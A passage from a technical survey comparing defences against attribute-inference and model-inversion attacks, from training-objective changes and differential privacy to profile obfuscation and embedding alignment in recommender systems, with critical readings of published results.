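A copy of the model trained only on labels can still produce confidence scores. If the copy has learned that marriage raises the chance of a high income, the attacker can run CSMIA on it as often as they like without the operator seeing the queries.

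## Changing the training objective or the network

An attacker who copies a model also copies whatever link between marriage and income it has learned. A defender can try to train a model that relies less on marital status in the first place, by giving the training a second goal besides accuracy or by changing the structure of the network. The four main changes to training are:

| Method | What the trainer minimises | What the method tries to hide |
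|---|---|---|
| Mutual information regularisation | Task loss + β × the information in the prediction about the input | Details of the record that the task doesn't need |
| Adversarial head | Task loss − λ × the loss of a second network that guesses the attribute | The sensitive attribute |
| Fairness constraint | Task loss, with a cap on differences in error rates between groups | Differences between groups |
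| Differentially private training | Task loss, using clipped and noisy gradients | Any one person's record |

Task loss is the usual measure of a model's errors. The defender chooses the weights β and λ, and higher values usually increase protection and reduce accuracy.

### Limiting the information in a prediction

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In the earlier example of 1,000 men, half are married, half have high incomes, and the marriage rule is correct for 70% of them. The uncertainty about a man's marital status is one bit, and knowing his income reduces it by 0.12 bits. If the correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the reduction would be only 0.007 bits.

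The defence comes from Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*. Their loss penalises information about the whole input record *X* in the prediction *Ŷ*:

task loss + λ I(X; Ŷ)

Kabir and colleagues, who tested the defence later, describe a narrower penalty on information about the sensitive attribute *t* alone:

task loss + β I(t; Ŷ)

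The two penalties differ in how much they restrict useful information. The sensitive attribute is part of the record, so limiting information about the record also limits information about the attribute. But it restricts useful information just as much. Suppose a defender wants to guarantee, using only this limit, that a prediction reveals no more than 0.12 bits about marital status. The prediction could then carry no more than 0.12 bits about income either, so the model would be right about income at most 70% of the time.

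Training rarely needs to go that far, because the combined loss favours discarding details that don't help the task. But marital status helps predict income, so a penalty on the whole record may remove many harmless details before it removes marital status. The narrower penalty acts on the attribute directly, but the defender must choose that attribute in advance, and other attributes get no protection.

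Mutual information is hard to calculate for a neural network, so Wang and colleagues use an information bottleneck, which usually works like this:

1. The first layers turn each record into a random code, drawn from a distribution that depends on the record.
2. The remaining layers make the prediction from the code alone.
3. The penalty grows as each record's distribution moves away from a fixed reference distribution, which is the same for everyone.

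If every record's code were drawn from the reference distribution, the codes would reveal nothing about the records. The prediction depends only on the code, so it can't reveal more about the record than the code does.

Kabir and colleagues tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.4 on census records in which the correlation between marriage and income was 0.4 among men and 0.1 among women. The penalty narrowed the ASRD, the gap in attack accuracy between the sexes, only when β was high enough to make the model much less accurate. They also designed a group-aware version, DAMIR, which calculates the penalty only on the records of the more exposed group. Against CSMIA, DAMIR narrowed the gap a little with a modest loss of accuracy, but closing it still required a large loss. Against LOMIA, DAMIR narrowed the gap only with a large loss of accuracy.

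In earlier tests by Dibbo and colleagues, the original defence made untargeted attacks less successful, but it sometimes made the risk more uneven. It may therefore suit a defender who wants to reduce the average risk. It protected the most exposed group less well in these tests than BCorr, which rebalances the training records.

### Training against a simulated attacker

An adversarial head is a small extra network that plays the attacker during training. The trainer repeats these steps:

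1. Feed the head the model's prediction, or the values in one of its hidden layers.
2. Adjust the head so that it guesses the sensitive attribute better.
3. Adjust the main model so that it predicts income well while the head guesses badly.

Written as one objective, with θ for the model's weights and φ for the head's, this is

min over θ, max over φ of [ L_task(θ) − λ L_head(θ, φ) ].

After training, the defender discards the head and releases the model.

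If the head receives only the prediction, the hidden layers can still contain the attribute, and the neuron attack can still infer it from them. Giving the head a hidden layer's output instead can extend the protection to that layer and everything the network calculates from it, though earlier layers may still leak the attribute.

A head that fails to predict the attribute also proves little about other attackers, since a larger network might succeed. A fair test is to freeze the finished model's weights and train a new, stronger attack network against it.

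When the attribute and the label are linked, even ideal training can't fully protect the attribute without losing some accuracy. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* describes work from 2019 by Zhao, Chi, Tian and Gordon, who framed the defence as a contest of this kind and proved a lower limit on the trade-off between privacy and utility. A simple case shows why a limit exists. Among the 1,000 men, 70% of the married and 30% of the single have high incomes. To make its predictions independent of marital status, a model must predict a high income for the same share *q* of both groups. It is therefore wrong about at least |0.7 − *q*| of the married men and |*q* − 0.3| of the single men. These shares add up to at least 0.4, and the groups are equally large, so the model is wrong about at least 20% of all the men, however good its other data. With a correlation of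 0.1, the minimum would be 5%.

### Equalising error rates

Fairness researchers developed their constraints to stop models from treating groups unequally. One common rule, equalised odds, requires that for each true label *y*

Pr(Ŷ = high | group A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = high | group B, Y = y).

Both groups must have the same rate of correct predictions among high earners and the same rate of incorrect predictions among low earners. A trainer can enforce this with exponentiated gradient, which trains a model, measures the remaining differences between groups, raises the penalty on the largest ones and trains again. The final predictor is a random mixture of the resulting models.

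Another rule, demographic parity, requires the model to predict a high income equally often in both groups, whatever the true labels. The two rules stop different attackers. An attacker who sees only the predicted label for a man's real record can guess his marital status with a balanced accuracy of at most

½ (1 + |Pr(high | married) − Pr(high | single)|).

The attacker's accuracy is 70% when the model predicts income perfectly. This model already satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors in either group. Demographic parity would reduce the attacker's accuracy to 50%, but would introduce the 20% error calculated above. Equalised odds is weaker, ensuring only that an attacker who already knows the man's true income gains nothing from the prediction.

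Experiments on fairness constraints seem to disagree. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, tested exponentiated gradient and adversarial debiasing, a fairness method that uses an adversarial head. Both worked against their black-box attack, which infers the attribute from the model's predictions. The only cost was the loss of utility that fairness training normally brings. Kabir and colleagues applied exponentiated gradient with equalised odds and found little benefit:

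| Before → after the constraint | Census19 | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|
| ASRD between the sexes, CSMIA | 12.52 → 11.45 | 12.12 → 11.45 |
| ASRD between the sexes, LOMIA | 14.97 → 11.90 | 14.45 → 13.28 |
| Largest difference in error rates | 0.067 → 0.022 | 0.033 → 0.022 |
| Model accuracy, men | 73.2% → 70.7% | 72.5% → 71.8% |
| Model accuracy, women | 78.2% → 70.3% | 74.1% → 68.1% |

The two teams probably got different results because they equalised different things. Aalmoes and colleagues removed differences between people with different values of the sensitive attribute. Kabir and colleagues seem to have removed differences between men and women, while their attacker on Census19 tried to infer marital status. Their constraint made the error rates for the two sexes much more alike. But a model can have equal error rates for men and women and still rely more heavily on marital status for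 men, for whom it better predicts income. The result is therefore weak evidence against a constraint on marital status itself. It does show that a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy, which fell by eight percentage points for women on Census19.

Even a constraint on the right attribute could leave a gap for CSMIA, because CSMIA compares two versions of the same person's record, while the constraint compares married people with single people. Suppose married men work longer hours, so a model using only hours gives them an average score of 0.6 for a high income, against 0.4 for single men. If training requires equal averages, the model may learn to subtract 0.2 from the score of every married man. The averages then match, but changing any man's record from "single" to "married" lowers his score by 0.2. CSMIA would then guess "single" for high earners and usually be wrong, and an adaptive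 attacker would reverse the guess. Deleting the marital status column removes this gap, and the constraint can then work on the other columns that act as proxies.

Equalised odds has a firmer theoretical basis against property inference, in which the attacker wants to know the make-up of the training set. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, considers an attacker who tries to tell which of two populations a model learned from. The defender trains the model on one population, then continues training on the other with a penalty for unequal error rates. Naidu proves that the attacker's advantage is at most

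Δ × W,

where Δ is the largest remaining difference in error rates between groups and *W* measures how much the make-up of the two populations differs. On census income data, the gap that the attacker exploits fell from about 15% to under 4%. This could hide whether a hospital trained its model mostly on women, but it doesn't stop anyone from inferring a particular patient's ethnicity. Naidu also cites evidence that fairness constraints can make membership inference easier.

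### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much the model can depend on any one record. Take two training sets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models. The training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

At ε = 1, including someone's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

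Trainers usually achieve this by altering the gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the model's weights. The task loss stays the same. Another survey titled *SoK*, by Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), covers the use of differential privacy in encrypted training and describes the standard method:

1. Pick a random batch of records and calculate a separate gradient *g* for each one.
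2. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, K / ‖g‖), so that none is longer than *K*.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to *K*.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Clipping limits an unusual record's effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Calculating a separate gradient for each record takes time. According to the survey, a naive implementation can make training a three-layer network 200 times slower.

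Jayaraman and Evans trained networks this way with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They then ran the neuron attack to find Hispanic patients in Texas-100X and Asian people in Census19.

| | Texas-100X, undefended | Texas-100X, ε = 1 | Census19, undefended | Census19, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, training records | 61% | 30% | 88% | 86% |
| Task accuracy, new records | 46% | 30% | 86% | 86% |
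| Attack PPV, 5,000 outside records | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Attack PPV, 500 outside records | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Attack PPV, 50 outside records | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The defence removed the overfitting, since each model became equally accurate on training records and new ones. Accuracy on new records fell by 16 percentage points on Texas-100X, where the model chooses among 100 surgical procedures, but did not fall on Census19.

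The attack worked about as well as before. On Census19 its PPV rose slightly, though the increases were mostly within the variation between runs. Jayaraman and Evans link the rise to the ten neurons that the attack uses, whose average correlation with Asian race went from 0.29 to 0.38. An attacker with 500 outside records could infer much more with the protected model than by imputation from those records alone, which had a PPV of only 0.25.

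Adding enough noise can stop an attack, but it may also make the model unusable. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* notes that when Fredrikson and colleagues protected their warfarin model strongly enough to prevent genotype inference, the doses it recommended would have exposed patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

### What a guarantee about one record covers

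Removing one of the 1,000 men changes the correlation between marriage and income by only about 0.001. A differentially private model can learn this correlation with or without his record, so in both cases an attacker can use the model to guess his marital status.

To hide the link, the guarantee would have to cover a much larger change. For example, removing 400 of the 700 men who fit the marriage rule would leave 300 who fit it and 300 who don't, with no correlation. A guarantee for one record extends to groups, but it weakens with every person added. For 400 records, ignoring δ, the factor e^ε becomes e^(400ε), which has 174 digits at ε = 1. Keeping the factor at about 2.7 for the whole group would require ε = 1/400.

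In general, for the guarantee to cover a change to all *n* records in a training set with the factor still near 2.7, ε would have to be about 1/*n*. Replacing the whole training set would then make little difference to the model, so the model couldn't learn to predict income either.

Differential privacy bounds the extra risk from contributing one's own record. If an attacker would guess a person's attribute correctly half the time without that person's record in the training data, including the record can raise this to at most 82% at ε = 1. At the same ε, a membership inference attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of the people in the training data.

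The measured effect of a person's own record can be much smaller than these limits. In the tests on Census19 at ε = 1, the neuron attack had a PPV of 0.88 for people in the training data and 0.89 for people outside it.

### Steering trees away from the attribute

A defender can also limit how a model uses the sensitive attribute, instead of adding a penalty to the loss. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* does this for decision trees, and for random forests and AdaBoost, which combine many trees. A decision tree repeatedly splits the records into groups with similar labels, choosing each split to reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. A feature's importance is the total entropy reduction from its splits, weighted by the number of records each split affects and scaled so that the importances of all features add up to 1.

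Goldsteen, Ezov and Farkash, who wrote the paper, tried three ways to lower the importance of a sensitive feature:

- **Weights.** Multiply the entropy of any split on the feature by 1 + *w*, where *w* is between 0 and 1. If splitting on marital status gives an entropy of 0.60 and splitting on working hours gives 0.70, the tree normally chooses marital status. With *w* = 0.25, the first figure becomes 0.75 and the tree chooses hours.
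- **Levels.** Forbid splits on the feature near the top of the tree, where they affect the most records.
- **Number of splits.** Stop using the feature after a fixed number of splits. The tree grows one level at a time, so that one side doesn't use up the allowance.

Limiting the number of splits worked for at least one feature with every combination of model and dataset, while the other two methods worked only with some. In one test on nursery school applications, the researchers used weights to protect one to six features at once. The decision tree's accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 92.7%. With six protected features, their combined importance fell from 0.507 to 0.243. Some other features were harder to replace, and reducing their importance significantly reduced accuracy.

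The researchers attacked features that they couldn't delete without a significant loss of model accuracy. One was marital happiness in a social survey, with an importance of 0.315. Both black-box and white-box attacks on the decision trees became less accurate as the feature's importance fell, while the accuracy of an attack that didn't use the model stayed about the same.

Two further experiments helped to show that importance was the cause. When the researchers made a model less accurate by restricting other features, attacks on the sensitive feature worked as well as before. When they restricted the social survey's other features to make marital happiness more important, while keeping the model's accuracy almost constant, the attacks improved. Protecting one attribute can therefore make the model rely more on another private one, so a defender should measure attacks on every sensitive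 attribute, including unrestricted ones.

Importance is also an average over all the records. A feature that appears only deep in the tree has low importance, but it can still decide the prediction for a few people, who may remain exposed. Restricting the levels where the feature can appear pushes it towards these small groups. An earlier experiment by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart suggests that placing the feature deeper doesn't always make attacks harder. In their tree, attacks failed more often when the sensitive feature was near the top, where splits affect the most records, or near the bottom than when it was in the middle. Putting it at the top also gave the best accuracy, but they tested only one feature in one dataset.

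### Depth and compression

Making a network deeper or shallower offers little protection. Kabir and colleagues attacked networks with two, three and four hidden layers on Census19:

| Attack accuracy | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSMIA, everyone | 60.7% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| LOMIA, everyone | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| CSMIA, chosen 5%, by state | 71.9% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
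| LOMIA, chosen 5%, by state | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| CSMIA, chosen 10%, nested groups | 69.0% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| LOMIA, chosen 10%, nested groups | 70.6% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

Untargeted CSMIA improved by about three points as the network went from two layers to four. The targeted attacks hardly changed, which makes sense if all three networks learned the same link between marriage and income. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the architecture of such networks doesn't influence their vulnerability, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Their default network had layers of only 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and a much larger one could memorise more. Other design choices, such as the skip connections common in image models, need separate tests.

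A more drastic change is to compress each record before the main model sees it. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, describes a system in which the data owner runs an encoder, a network that turns each record into a short list of numbers, and sends only those numbers to an outside service. The training loss is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ L_prediction + λ₂ L_representation + λ₃ L_regularisation + λ₄ L_reconstruction

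The first term rewards codes that help predict the label. For classification, the second pulls the codes of each class towards a common centre. The third keeps the codes' overall arrangement stable. The fourth would reward codes that let a decoder rebuild the input, so its recommended weight is zero.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to two numbers. A simple classifier trained on these codes was right 98.61% of the time, compared with 92.42% for the same kind of classifier trained on the raw pixels. Samuelson, an executive at the company behind the system, presents this as evidence that privacy no longer has to reduce accuracy. But the encoder is a deep network that learned from the labels, and it did most of the classifying. A fairer comparison would train a network like the encoder on the raw pixels.

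Samuelson also argues that nobody can reconstruct the input from its code, because many inputs share the same code. This protects against reconstruction but not necessarily against attribute inference, where the attacker needs only one bit, such as "married" or "single", which two numbers stored in 64 bits can easily hold. Even a code that revealed only the correct income class would let an attacker guess the marital status of 700 of the 1,000 men. The MNIST benchmark measures accuracy and doesn't test for this kind of leak. A defender can check for it by training a new classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the codes and comparing its success with imputation from the same outside data.

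## Recommender systems: altered user profiles compared with altered training

A recommender system also represents each person as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A film service, for example, starts with a large table that has a row for each user and a column for each film, and records which films each user has watched or rated. Training then gives every user and every film an embedding of perhaps 32 or 64 numbers, so that users' embeddings match those of the films they like. The service recommends the unseen films whose embeddings best match the user's.

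A user's row, or profile, is both training data and evidence about the user. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender could infer a user's gender with high accuracy from ratings alone, as long as a fairly small number of other users disclosed theirs. Changing the profiles can therefore protect users directly, and it also changes what the model learns.

The table has no column for gender, so the defender can't delete one and an attacker can't use CSMIA to try its possible values. Instead, the attacker collects data on users who have disclosed their gender, trains a classifier on it and applies the classifier to everyone else. The classifier's input may be profiles, embeddings or recommendations, depending on what the attacker can access. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) reports that even a simple attack on recommendations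 did much better than random guessing, and proposes replacing part of each recommendation list with random items. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) shows that item embeddings can reveal which items they represent, which can help an attacker re-identify users.

The usual measure of task utility here is NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant films near the top of the list. If a test hides one film that the user watched, the recommender scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for ranking it third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten.

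### Adding films typical of the other gender

BlurMe, the defence that Weinsberg and colleagues proposed, disguises a user's profile with extra items. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, describe how it works. To protect a man, the defender takes these steps:

1. Train a simple classifier that gives each film a weight and predicts gender from the profile.
2. Rank the films by how strongly they point to "female".
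3. Take a fixed number of films from the top of the list, skipping any he has rated, and add them to his profile with an average rating.

His profile now looks more like a woman's. But BlurMe draws on the same list of films for every man, so the same few films turn up in many men's profiles. Strucks, Slokom and Larson, in *BlurM(or)e* (2019), found that simple plots of the data can reveal that someone has applied BlurMe and which films it affected, and they proposed an extension to fix this. *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data* (2021) introduced PerBlur, which adds and removes films and chooses them to suit each user.

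### Changing only the stereotypical profiles

Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, argue that the risk comes from a whole profile that fits a stereotype, not from single films. Their method, stereotypicality-based obfuscation (SBO), therefore leaves many users alone:

1. For each film, find the share of men and the share of women who watched it.
2. Give the film a score for men, equal to the men's share minus the women's share, divided by the larger of the two. Its score for women is the same number with the opposite sign.
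3. Average the scores of the films in each user's profile, and select the users whose average is at or above a threshold, such as the mean for all users.
4. For each selected user, pick candidate films, up to 10% of the number in the profile. For removal, these are the most stereotypical films the user has watched. For addition, they are the most counter-stereotypical films the user hasn't watched.
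5. Remove or add each candidate with a probability equal to the size of its score, ignoring the sign.

If 30% of men and 12% of women have watched a film, its score for men is (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30 = 0.6. When the film is a candidate for removal from a man's profile, SBO removes it with 60% probability.

Escobedo and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million ratings of 3,416 films by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. Their attacker was a small neural network that learned from the altered profiles of 80% of the users and guessed the gender of the rest. The table also shows the ranking score of LightGCN, a recommender that learns from a graph linking users to films.

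| Change to the profiles | Attacker's balanced accuracy | LightGCN ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.366 |
| SBO, removing films | 0.566 | 0.361 |
| SBO, adding films | 0.833 | 0.317 |
| SBO, half removing and half adding | 0.726 | 0.342 |
| Removing films at random | 0.608 | 0.312 |
| Adding films at random | 0.597 | 0.359 |
| PerBlur, removing films | 0.660 | 0.366 |
| PerBlur, adding films | 0.616 | 0.358 |

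Removing stereotypical films cut the attacker's lead over chance by a little under half and lowered the ranking score by about 1%. With this many users, sampling alone would typically shift balanced accuracy by about 0.007, so the 0.052 drop in the attacker's accuracy is probably real, but the 0.010 drop from random removal may be due to chance. The published figures are each method's best across its settings, so a defender who picks the settings in advance may do slightly worse.

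On the music dataset LFM-2B-100k, removal lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.550 to 0.514, but the attacker was already doing little better than chance. The results for adding songs are hard to use because SBO and a simpler variant have identical scores to four decimal places at two different settings, which would be unlikely if the methods had produced different profiles.

### How added films can expose users

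Surprisingly, adding counter-stereotypical films raised the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.618 to 0.833, as the table shows. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the size of the pool from which SBO draws the films. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the added films formed a pattern the attacker could recognize.

Suppose 5 men and 40 women in MovieLens-1M have watched a certain film. Its score for men is about −0.95, so it is near the top of the list of films to add to men's profiles. If it becomes a candidate for 2,000 men, SBO adds it to about 1,900 of their profiles. The people with this film in their profile go from 89% women to 98% men. An attacker who learned from the original profiles would wrongly take the film as a sign that these men are women, but one who learns from the altered profiles finds that the film now indicates a man, and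 far more men have it than before.

The other results fit this explanation. When the researchers added every candidate film, with no random selection, the attacker's balanced accuracy rose further, to 0.875. When they halved the number of candidates, it was 0.736. Random additions don't depend on gender, so they leave no such signature, and they lowered accuracy to 0.597. PerBlur, which varies its choices between users, left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.616.

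Removing entries is probably harder to detect. Only 4.8% of the possible user-film pairs in MovieLens-1M have an entry, so one more gap in a profile doesn't stand out. Attacking the same altered profiles with two classifiers, one trained on original profiles and the other on altered ones, would test this explanation directly.

The result matters in practice because an adaptive attacker can often get altered profiles to learn from. If a service publishes its altered table and some users disclose their gender elsewhere, the attacker can train on those users' altered profiles, using the disclosed genders as labels.

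### Altering one's own public data

Users can also change what an attacker reads without trying to change what any model learns. Jia and Gong's AttriGuard does this by altering a user's public ratings. For each possible value of the attribute, it finds the smallest change that would make its own classifier infer that value, then picks one of these changes at random. It doesn't need to know the true value, and its random choice should make a signature harder to exploit than BlurMe's fixed switch. On app ratings by 16,238 people, attacks without the defence identified a user's city correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. Changing at most four ratings per user on average cut the accuracy of several attacks by 75%, including some adapted to the defence. That is still a large change for people who had rated 23 apps on average, and Jia and Gong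 measured how many ratings changed, not how much worse the recommendations became. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to online posts, from which language models can infer age, income or location. Its tool rewrites the most revealing words before the user posts. On synthetic comments, this cut the accuracy of GPT-4o's inferences from 71% to 28%. The tool can also append text that makes a model refuse to answer, which cut the accuracy of the open model Llama 2 7B from 54% to below 2%. Finding that text requires access to a model's token probabilities, and an attacker could presumably delete it before running the query, leaving only the rewriting to protect the user.

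### Aligning embeddings during training

The model-side defences leave the profiles alone and try to remove gender from the embeddings. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, compare four of them:

- **Differential privacy**, in the version tested here, adds noise to the embeddings after training.
- **Attribute unlearning** takes a trained model and moves the embeddings of men and women closer together, without using the original training data. Ordinary unlearning would not help, because it forgets particular records and gender was never in them.
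- **Adversarial training** uses a simulated attacker, like the adversarial heads described earlier.
- **RAID** moves the embeddings of the different groups towards a shared distribution during training.

RAID works in two phases:

1. Train the recommender normally until the embeddings reflect people's tastes.
2. Sort the embeddings into groups by the sensitive attribute, such as one cloud of points for men and another for women.
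3. Calculate a central cloud that lies between them.
4. Continue training, with a penalty on the distance between each group's cloud and the central one.
5. Recalculate the central cloud at intervals, because the embeddings keep moving.

The second phase starts at step 2 and minimises

L_rec + η Σᵢ W²(Pᵢ, P*),

where L_rec is the recommender's usual loss, Pᵢ is the cloud for group *i*, P* is the central cloud and η sets the strength of the defence. W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. The central cloud is the P that minimises

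Σᵢ λᵢ W²(Pᵢ, P) − τ H(P).

The weight λᵢ grows with the size of the group, so the larger group moves less. H measures how spread out the cloud is, and τ sets how much the method rewards spread.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. Half the men are at 2 and half at 4, while half the women are at 6 and half at 8. If 70% of users are men and τ is zero, the central cloud has half its points at 3.2 and half at 5.2. The men move up by 1.2 and the women move down by 2.8. Gender can no longer be inferred from the number, but the two kinds of taste within each gender remain separate. Moving everyone to 4.2 would also hide gender, but it would erase the difference in taste, so the method rewards spread.

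If the clouds of embeddings matched exactly, no classifier that reads only the embeddings could beat chance, but training only brings them close together and doesn't guarantee an exact match. Feng and colleagues attacked the embeddings of three recommenders trained on MovieLens-1M, using a neural network that learned from 80% of the users. Each table cell gives the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender, then the ranking score.

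| Defence | Matrix factorisation | Neural collaborative filtering | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 / 0.052 | 0.749 / 0.054 | 0.702 / 0.050 |
| Differential privacy | 0.443 / 0.024 | 0.734 / 0.007 | 0.429 / 0.022 |
| Attribute unlearning | 0.491 / 0.051 | 0.500 / 0.042 | 0.502 / 0.041 |
| Adversarial training | 0.611 / 0.049 | 0.518 / 0.047 | 0.598 / 0.043 |
| RAID | 0.500 / 0.046 | 0.500 / 0.047 | 0.500 / 0.044 |

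RAID reduced the attack to chance on all three models and lowered the ranking score by 12% to 13%. Across all four datasets, RAID's average loss in ranking score was 6%, compared with 9% for attribute unlearning, 15% for adversarial training and 59% for differential privacy. But attribute unlearning gave about the same protection on MovieLens-1M, and for matrix factorisation it kept a better ranking score than RAID did. It also doesn't need the training data. Feng and colleagues tried both methods during and after training on a smaller MovieLens dataset and found similar levels of protection. Applying them during training instead of after it raised RAID's ranking score from 0.081 to 0.085, but attribute unlearning's only from 0.0830 to 0.0835.

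### Is the attribute really gone?

A balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 usually means that the classifier gave everyone the same answer, and a different classifier may still detect some information about gender. Feng and colleagues tried other classifiers on MovieLens-1M, and some did slightly better against RAID. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.535. A support vector machine scored 0.410, so an attacker who reversed its guesses would have reached 0.590.

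The attack's score also rose from 0.500 when the attacker knew the gender of 20% of users to 0.533 when the attacker knew it for 80%. In a separate test of how often to recalculate the central cloud, the attack on LightGCN scored between 0.58 and 0.60, including at the paper's standard interval. On the music dataset Last.fm-360K, RAID lowered the score for LightGCN only from 0.731 to 0.644. RAID clearly weakens these attacks, but "no better than chance" overstates its effect.

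Adversarial training failed much more badly. On Last.fm-360K, it raised the attacker's balanced accuracy against neural collaborative filtering from 0.716 to 0.982. Feng and colleagues describe adversarial training as unstable. One possible reason is that training defeated the simulated attacker by rearranging the recommender's embeddings according to gender, and a new classifier then learned the new arrangement. This would resemble the signature that added films leave in user profiles.

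The results for differential privacy depend heavily on how researchers set it up. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the same dataset as the RAID study, and the two papers share several authors. With LightGCN, the attacker scored 0.663 in *LEGO* and 0.429 in the RAID study. With neural collaborative filtering, the difference went the other way, at 0.553 in *LEGO* and 0.734 in the RAID study. In both studies, the noise cut the ranking score for these two models by more than half. Over ten runs in *LEGO*, the attacker's balanced accuracy against a recent version of attribute unlearning had a standard deviation of six or seven percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

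LEGO hides several attributes at once. It makes one copy of the embeddings for each attribute, removes the information about that attribute from its copy, and takes a weighted average of the copies. If a user later wants to hide another attribute, the operator needs only one new copy and new weights. With LightGCN, hiding gender and age together lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy over the two attributes from 0.675 to 0.508, while the ranking score fell from 0.046 to 0.044. With neural collaborative filtering, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 0.719 to 0.563. Adversarial training lowered it further, to 0.467, with a similar ranking score.

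### The closest thing to a fair comparison

*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2020) compares a data-side defence, BlurMe, with a model-side defence, RAP, using the same data, attacker and attack point. The data come from MovieLens-100K, which contains 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. RAP trains a recommender against a simulated attacker who sees both the films a user has rated and the new recommendations.

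The real attacker trained a classifier on the profiles of 80% of the users. For each remaining user, the researchers removed 35 rated films, added 35 recommended ones and ran the attacker's classifier on the resulting list. The table shows the attacker's AUC (0.5 is chance) and the share of the 35 recommendations that were among the removed films.

| Defence | Gender | Age | Occupation | Correct recommendations |
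|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.705 | 0.833 | 15.6% |
| Differentially private noise on ratings | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.808 | 7.1% |
| BlurMe | 0.627 | 0.618 | 0.761 | 11.8% |
| RAP | 0.604 | 0.540 | 0.732 | 15.2% |

RAP has the best result in every column. Its lead over BlurMe on gender is only 0.023, which could easily be chance with about 190 test users, but its lead on age is larger. RAP also hides all three attributes with one model, while the defender has to run BlurMe separately for each.

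The comparison of utility is less fair. Beigi and colleagues used their own recommender for RAP and for the undefended case, but matrix factorisation for BlurMe. The gap between 15.2% and 11.8% may therefore come partly from the difference in recommenders. They give no score for matrix factorisation on unaltered profiles, so readers can't tell how much BlurMe itself reduced utility.

The undefended AUC stays at exactly 0.7662 whether the test replaces 35, 40 or 45 films, so it seems to have been measured on intact profiles. Users in this dataset had rated 129 films on average. Replacing 35 of those with recommendations from any system might make the attack somewhat less accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of RAP's training.

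The attacker was also not adaptive, because it had learned only from unaltered profiles. BlurMe lowered this attacker's AUC for gender from 0.766 to 0.627, whereas SBO's similar additions helped an attacker that had learned from altered profiles. This difference fits the signature explanation, although the datasets and methods differ. Both BlurMe and RAP might do much worse against an adaptive attacker.

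RAP's protection was also specific to the attributes it was trained to hide. When Beigi and colleagues trained it to hide only gender, the attacker's AUC for age was 0.679 instead of 0.540. Giving the simulated attacker more weight didn't always help either. As the weight increased, the real attack became less accurate up to a middle setting and then more accurate again.

### Why SBO and RAID can't be ranked

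The newer defences look easier to compare, because the studies of SBO and RAID both used MovieLens-1M, gender and LightGCN. But they measured different things:

| | SBO, removing films | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker reads | The altered profile | The embedding |
| Attacker's balanced accuracy, before → after | 0.618 → 0.566 | 0.702 → 0.500 |
| Films hidden for the ranking test | 20% of each user's films | One film per user |
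| Ranking score, before → after | 0.366 → 0.361 | 0.050 → 0.044 |

The two tests' ranking scores differ sevenfold before any defence is applied, mostly because finding a single hidden film is much harder than finding any one of several. A loss of 1% in one test and 12% in the other therefore doesn't show that SBO reduces recommendation quality less.

The attacks also differ in strength. An attacker with the profiles could train LightGCN on them and then attack the embeddings, as Feng and colleagues did. The profiles should therefore reveal about as much as the embeddings, and the figure of 0.618 without a defense probably reflects a weak classifier. A stronger attack might also exceed 0.566 on profiles altered by SBO.

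Escobedo and colleagues attacked only the altered profiles, so their results don't show how much gender information remains in a model trained on them. The missing experiment is to train LightGCN on profiles altered by SBO, attack its embeddings with the classifier from the RAID study, and compare the two defences at the same ranking score.

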